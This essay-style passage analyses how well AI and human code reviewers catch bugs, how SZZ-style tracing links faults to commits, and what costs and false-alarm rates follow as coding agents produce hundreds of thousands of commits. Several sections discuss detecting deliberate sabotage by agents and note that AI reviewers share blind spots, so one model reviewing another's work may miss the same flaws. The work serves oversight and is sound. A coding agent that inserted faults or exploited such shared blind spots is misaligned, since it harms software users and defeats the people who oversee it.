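Plain SZZ would be especially likely to overlook missing input checks, because it traces the lines that a fix removes or changes, and fixes for these flaws often only add lines. A review that missed such a flaw would then appear to have missed nothing. Paul and colleagues reduced this problem by also tracing the lines just before and after each added block.

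Anthropic's Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of reverts or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Tracking reverts and incidents is a reasonable way to detect a rise in faults that quickly disrupt the service. But a rise in vulnerabilities that take longer to surface could go unnoticed for years, and by then the team might have cut review time much further.

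### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers comment on pull requests, as human reviewers do. Researchers can test them on old changes whose bugs are now known. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 500 fixed bugs in open-source Python projects. They ran `git blame` on the lines that each fix had changed to find the pull request that had introduced the bug. A language model discarded bugs it judged impossible to recognise from the code alone, and the researchers kept only bugs they could trace to a single pull request, which left 174 bugs.

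In a test of nine AI reviewers, the best two found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1 percent of all the bugs. Four models were also asked to criticise and revise their own reviews, and all four then found a larger share of the bugs.

These rates may be too low, because `git blame` sometimes leads to the wrong commit, and reviewers can't find a bug in a pull request that doesn't contain it. They may also be too high, because the selection removed the bugs that are hardest to recognise. It probably also removed most bugs caused by missing checks, since `git blame` can't trace fixes that only add lines.

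The kernel's `Fixes:` tags avoid that last problem. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, used them to test Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel changes. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that Sashiko caught 53 percent of 1,000 recent bugs, up from just over 30 percent a couple of months earlier. Gushchin says some of the bugs, such as certain performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

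Other tests use different lists of right answers. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) took the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests and checked how many of them eight AI models also raised. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared an AI reviewer of that name with Claude Code. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's benchmark, which has a public ranking. Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, gives the scores of the reviewer that led that ranking on 11 October.

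| Test | AI reviewer | Share of known issues found | Share of comments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Best two of nine | 33–34% | Not measured |
| Gushchin | Sashiko | 53% | Not measured |
| Kumar | Eight models | 15–31% | Not given |
| *OpenCodeReview* | OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Claude Code, three models | 13–29% | 7–16% |
| Foma, on ReviewBench | Highest-ranked entry | 26% | 88% |

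Claude Code's results show the usual trade-off between the share of issues found and the share of comments that match an issue. With two of the models, it found 23 to 29 percent of the issues, but only 7 to 8 percent of its comments matched one. With the third, 16 percent of its comments matched, but it found only 13 percent of the issues. Some unmatched comments may still be right, because a pull request can contain real problems that aren't on the list.

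A reviewer can also write useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues used language models to judge each comment and found that 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but the tool missed more than 90 percent of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool only by its comments would have had no reason to suspect that it missed so many.

### The dispute over false alarms

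Kernel developers disagree about how often Sashiko's reviews are wrong. Sashiko's developers estimated its false positive rate at no more than about 20 percent (Speed, 2026, *Sashiko*). Two months later, a maintainer put the rate at roughly 80 to 90 percent (Kozlowski, 2026, *Stop false review statements*). Another developer in the same exchange trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones.

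Part of the disagreement may come from people counting different things. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60 percent, and that another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this was the share of reviews, not of comments. If Sashiko wrote 100 reviews with four comments each, and 60 of the reviews contained exactly one correct comment, the hit rate per review would be 60 percent. But only 60 of the 400 comments would be correct, so 85 percent would be false alarms. Both sides could therefore be describing the same tool accurately. Review quality may also vary between parts of the kernel, since Gushchin says that only some parts have good instructions for the AI.

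### Are AI reviewers better than people?

Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the Sashiko test, as Gushchin points out, but this follows from how the sample was chosen. A bug needs a fix in the kernel's history only if it got past review, so the sample excludes every bug that a human reviewer stopped, and the miss rate would be 100 percent however good the reviewers were.

Kumar's test has the opposite bias. It contains only issues that humans had raised, so the human reviewers score 100 percent, while the AI models score 15 to 31 percent. Neither test can show whether people or AI models are better reviewers. That would require both to review the same changes, with the flaws selected regardless of who found them.

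The results on planted vulnerabilities don't allow a comparison between AI and human reviewers either. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three AI reviewers each caught between 85 and 91 percent of 1,088 planted attacks, and all three missed 28 of them. People caught 3 to 68 percent in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, but the flaws and the code were different. The AI reviewers were also told to look for exploitable flaws and could run the code. If instructions matter as much for AI models as for people, we can infer little from these rates about a general-purpose reviewer that has to comment on everything from security to spelling.

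### Adding a second reviewer

The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is:

first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the flaws that the first one missed

Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all flaws. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If half of the flaws are obvious to both and the other half are invisible to both, they still miss half, and the second review catches nothing new.

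Sashiko caught 53 percent of the flaws in a test made up of bugs that humans had missed, so the result helps estimate what an AI reviewer would add to human review. If human reviewers miss 40 of 100 flawed changes and Sashiko catches 53 percent of those, about 19 get past both. This is a good argument for using an AI reviewer alongside human ones, even without knowing which is better. The benefit would be smaller if maintainers overlooked the correct comments among the false alarms. It could also be smaller for bugs that nobody has found yet, since somebody had eventually noticed all 1,000 bugs in the test.

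Different AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 28 of the 1,088 attacks (less than 3 percent) got past all three reviewers. If the reviewers' misses had been unrelated, about two would have. Combining the reviewers still worked better than using any one of them, but multiplying their miss rates would have made the combination look more than ten times as safe as it was.

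Human reviewers share blind spots too. A reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe won't object to it, and neither will a second reviewer who believes the same. This may be one reason the number of reviewers made no significant difference in Chromium OS. A reviewer who has different knowledge, or who is assigned to look for security problems, is likely to add more than another general reviewer.

An agent's work needs especially careful review because the reviewer may be the same model or one prone to similar mistakes. In 1Password's test, the two models that graded the patches usually overlooked an off-by-one error that both had made repeatedly. The kernel's maintainers had made the same error, so a human reviewer might not have done much better.

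Review and tracing can also fail on the same flaw. Most reviewers missed the unchecked number, and plain SZZ couldn't trace a fix that only added the check. An agent tracer might trace it, but only after somebody had noticed and fixed the flaw.

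## What changes when agents write thousands of commits

Kernel developers took about two weeks to re-review 435 commits from the University of Minnesota. Coding agents added about that many to open-source projects every hour at their recorded peak, between December 2025 and March 2026, when Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 320,000 commits a month with an agent's mark. In the 315,426 projects that had at least one such commit, the agents' share of all activity, excluding simpler bots, rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March. Some of that rise comes from how the projects were chosen, because the group includes projects that first used an agent in March and so had a share of zero in December.

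Newer figures from GitHub are much larger, but they generally include private projects, so they aren't comparable with the 320,000. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (Mercer, 2026) reports GitHub's count of 110 million pull requests that agents started in September 2026. That was over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March. GitHub also recorded 7.38 billion commits that month, by people and agents together, more than five times as many as a year earlier. GitHub evidently expects more growth, since *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system built to let thousands of agents send changes to one repository at once.

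The calculations below use 320,000 because it counts commits that an investigator could attribute to an agent. It is best read as a minimum.

### The computing bill

A tracer starts from fixes, and nobody knows in advance which fixes will lead to an agent's commit, so a project that wants to check its agents has to trace every fix. If March was the peak month, 320,000 agent commits made up 6.7 percent of activity in these projects, so the projects had about 4.8 million commits in total that month. About 42 percent of human commits in projects that use Claude Code contain words associated with bug fixes. At that rate, the projects would have about 2 million fixes to trace each month.

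Risse and Böhme report what Simple-SZZ-Agent cost with different models and agent platforms. Four of their eight combinations show the range:

| Platform and model | F1 | Cost per fix | Cost of 2 million fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 0.79 | $0.04 | $80,000 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | $0.09 | $180,000 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | $0.38 | $760,000 |
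| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | $0.63 | $1,260,000 |

Paying more doesn't reliably improve accuracy, as the last two rows show. Even $760,000 is only about $2.40 a month for each of the 315,426 projects, so computing costs shouldn't stop anyone from tracing their own fixes. But if 42 percent of the 7.38 billion commits across GitHub in September were fixes, tracing them all with the cheapest combination would cost about $120 million for that month.

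The cost per fix hardly depended on the number of candidate commits, but F1 fell to 0.72 when there were more than 1,000. Agents could push many more files past 1,000 commits, since a file that receives 20 a day reaches that number in 50 days. However, the files with the longest histories may also be the most complicated, so extra commits alone might not lower the score.

Failed searches also tended to use more computing than successful ones in almost all the combinations, so an unusually long search is a reason to check its answer more carefully.

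### Reviewers' time

Checking the answers could cost more than producing them. If 5 percent of the 2 million fixes were traced to an agent's commit, and a person needed ten minutes to confirm each one, checking would take about 16,700 hours a month, or roughly 100 people working full time. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $830,000, more than tracing all 2 million fixes with the most accurate combination.

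The people who could do this work are already busy reviewing new changes. The best evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and by April 2026 the company had roughly reached it. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

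The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests, because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the same amount of time by the end. The number that received a written human comment rose by two-thirds, from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

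AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written, so in most cases an AI was reviewing code written by another AI, or possibly by the same model.

The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but these measures would mostly miss faults that take longer than two weeks to surface. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers is probably lower at most other firms.

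Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce human reviewers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers' overall workload from pull requests rose after their open-source projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer. Pull requests from bots also became larger and more numerous. It is hard to tell whether the reviewer caused these increases. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too many pull requests.

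Some of the extra work is poor. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7 percent of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9 percent called them a major one. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many of these projects can't pay for more reviewers because they have no reliable income.

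Usually only one person looks at an agent's work. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida and Hou examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, and in 78.9 percent of them a single developer reviewed the work and made any repairs. The median project received only one or two agent pull requests in those three months, which one person can presumably manage, but a single developer still usually did this work in small projects that received more than 30.

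The developer who asks an agent for a change may be the only person who reads it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often somebody other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in AI developers' public projects. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI got such a review, and the rate was typically about eight points lower for those that showed signs of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

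### Commits that arrive before the first fix

While a fault waits for its fix, the agent that wrote it keeps working. For an agent that makes 1,000 commits a month, the delays reported earlier translate into these backlogs:

| Delay before the fix | Commits the agent adds meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 25 days (the Pytest bug) | about 830 |
| 88 days (median in Patel and colleagues' sample) | about 2,900 |
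| 1,078 days (median lifetime of a vulnerability) | about 36,000 |

The average project has far less to reread. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in 17,295 projects over about eight months, or roughly six per project per month. At that rate, a project would accumulate about 18 commits in 88 days, which one person could reread in an afternoon.

If the fault comes from the model itself, investigators may have to reread its work in every project that uses it. Claude Code made 886,122 marked commits in the five months to April 2026, about 177,000 a month. At that rate, it would make more than 500,000 in 88 days.

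### False alarms

Reviewers can't reread that many commits, so an automatic check has to choose which ones they see. Suppose that 32 of the 320,000 commits in a month are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and that the check catches 90 percent of the harmful commits and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would raise about 29 true alarms and 3,200 false ones, so only one alarm in 112 would be real. Reviewing every alarm at ten minutes each would take about 540 hours.

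These error rates are close to those Qu reported for VulnBERT, the predictor trained on kernel commits, so they are not pessimistic. False alarms outnumber true ones because only one commit in 10,000 is harmful, and wrongly flagging even a small share of the rest produces many false alarms.

A second check can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, requiring both to flag a commit removes 99 percent of the false alarms:

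| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 29 | 3,200 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag the commit, unrelated mistakes | 26 | 32 | 45% |
| Both must flag it, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 26 | 960 | 2.6% |
| Either may flag it, unrelated mistakes | 32 | 6,400 | 0.5% |

In the second row, 58 commits are left to read, which is less than ten hours' work, but three additional harmful commits are missed. The third row is probably closer to what would happen, because two predictors trained on similar data may both treat large changes as dangerous, and the second would then repeat many of the first one's errors.

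Shared blind spots cause a different problem under the last rule, which is meant to catch what a single check misses. The rule finds nearly all 32 harmful commits only if the second check is good at recognising the three that the first misses. If both miss the same three, the total stays at 29 and the second check adds only false alarms. Yang and colleagues found in their test that AI reviewers do tend to miss the same attacks.

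A check that reads only the code also can't tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one, which matters if "harmful" means sabotage. Suppose 10 percent of the 320,000 commits contain an honest mistake. A check that catches 90 percent of faults of either kind would flag about 28,800 honest mistakes along with the 29 acts of sabotage. Most of those alarms would be useful, because they lead to faults that need repair, but almost none would be a good reason to suspect the agent. To lower the false alarm rate for sabotage to 1 percent, the check would need evidence from outside the code, such as the record of the agent's session.

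### How agents change the history

Agents also change the commit history that a tracer has to search, because their commits tend to be larger. In a small sample from projects that use the agent OpenHands, Khosravani and Mockus found that the agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. One of the agent's commits added 143,802 lines. Even if a tracer had correctly linked a fault to that commit, the investigator would still have known very little about where the fault was.

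Frequent rewriting makes it harder to trace a fault to the commit that introduced it. Suppose that agents rewrite a random 20 percent of a file's lines each month without changing the faulty logic. The chance that `git blame` on the faulty line still leads to the original commit is 0.8 to the power of the number of months, or 51 percent after three months and 7 percent after a year. If they rewrite 5 percent a month, the figures are 86 and 54 percent. An agent tracer can trace back past these later edits, but it has to recognise for each one that the fault was already there.

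Squash merging leaves the tracer fewer commits to choose from, so the tracer is more likely to identify the right one, but that commit contains all of the pull request's changes. The pull request's page usually still lists the original commits, so an investigator can continue the search there.

Squashing also removes the record of faults that an agent introduced and then repaired before the merge. This doesn't harm users, but investigators lose some of the best evidence of the agent's habitual mistakes.

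More of the fixes now come from agents too. In 18 of 20 projects Khosravani and Mockus examined, the share of commits that fix bugs rose after the project adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points across the group. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

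More fixes give a tracer more places to start, and agents usually describe their fixes at length. Those descriptions should help, since SZZ-Agent did nearly as well from a fix's message alone. But a message is useful only if it identifies the real cause, and many of the security patches in 1Password's tests left the cause in place. If a later fix changes lines that such a patch added, plain SZZ will trace the vulnerability to that patch instead of the commit that created it.

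### What volume makes easier

Investigators can detect an agent's habits more easily when it has made many commits. Suppose that human programmers omit a certain safety check in 1 of every 10,000 commits and an agent omits it in 1 of every 1,000. After 1,000 commits, the agent has probably made the mistake about once, which proves nothing because humans would have about a 10 percent chance of making it at least once. After 10,000 commits, the agent has made it about ten times, compared with about once for humans. At the human rate, the chance of ten or more omissions is about 1 in 9 million. Even an investigator who tested for 1,000 different mistakes would be very unlikely to see such a result by chance.

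This works much better than comparing total bug rates because any single kind of mistake is rare, so a few extra cases stand out.

The first fix also arrives sooner when there are many copies of a flaw, because any of them may be the one that somebody notices. Suppose that an agent introduces *r* copies a day, and that each copy waits an average of *m* days for its fix, with the exponential distribution used earlier. The chance that nobody has fixed any copy by day *t* is about e^(−*rt*²/2*m*), so the median wait for the first fix is √(2*m* ln 2 ÷ *r*). If 1 percent of the agent's commits contain the flaw, and the copies surface as slowly as vulnerabilities do, with a mean of 1,501 days, the results are:

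| Commits a month | Median wait for the first fix | Commits by then | Copies of the flaw by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 days | about 830 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 79 days | about 2,600 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 25 days | about 8,300 | 83 |

An agent that works ten times as fast is caught in about a third of the time, but it does more damage because it has left about three times as many copies by then.

Once somebody has traced the first copy, finding the others is much easier than finding unknown sabotage. In the middle row, there are 26 copies in about 2,600 commits. A check for this one flaw, with the same error rates as before, would raise 23 true alarms and 26 false ones. It would raise far fewer false alarms than the earlier check's 3,200 because there are far fewer commits to search, and a larger share of its alarms would be true because the flaw is in 1 commit in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

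Risse and Böhme suggest that the short search patterns their agent derives from a fix could help find similar bugs elsewhere, though they did not test this. Searching for exact text would often miss those bugs. A search for `name_at` finds that function, but in another project the coding agent would have given the function and the list different names. A better search would look for any function that uses a position from its caller without checking it first, which a static analyser or a language model could do.

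A single project will rarely have enough commits to show that an agent repeats a flaw. In a project with 18 Claude Code commits over 88 days, a flaw that occurs in 1 percent of the agent's commits would most likely not appear, and a maintainer who did find it could not tell that it was recurring. The company that developed the agent, or a host such as GitHub, could compare flaws traced to the agent across thousands of projects.
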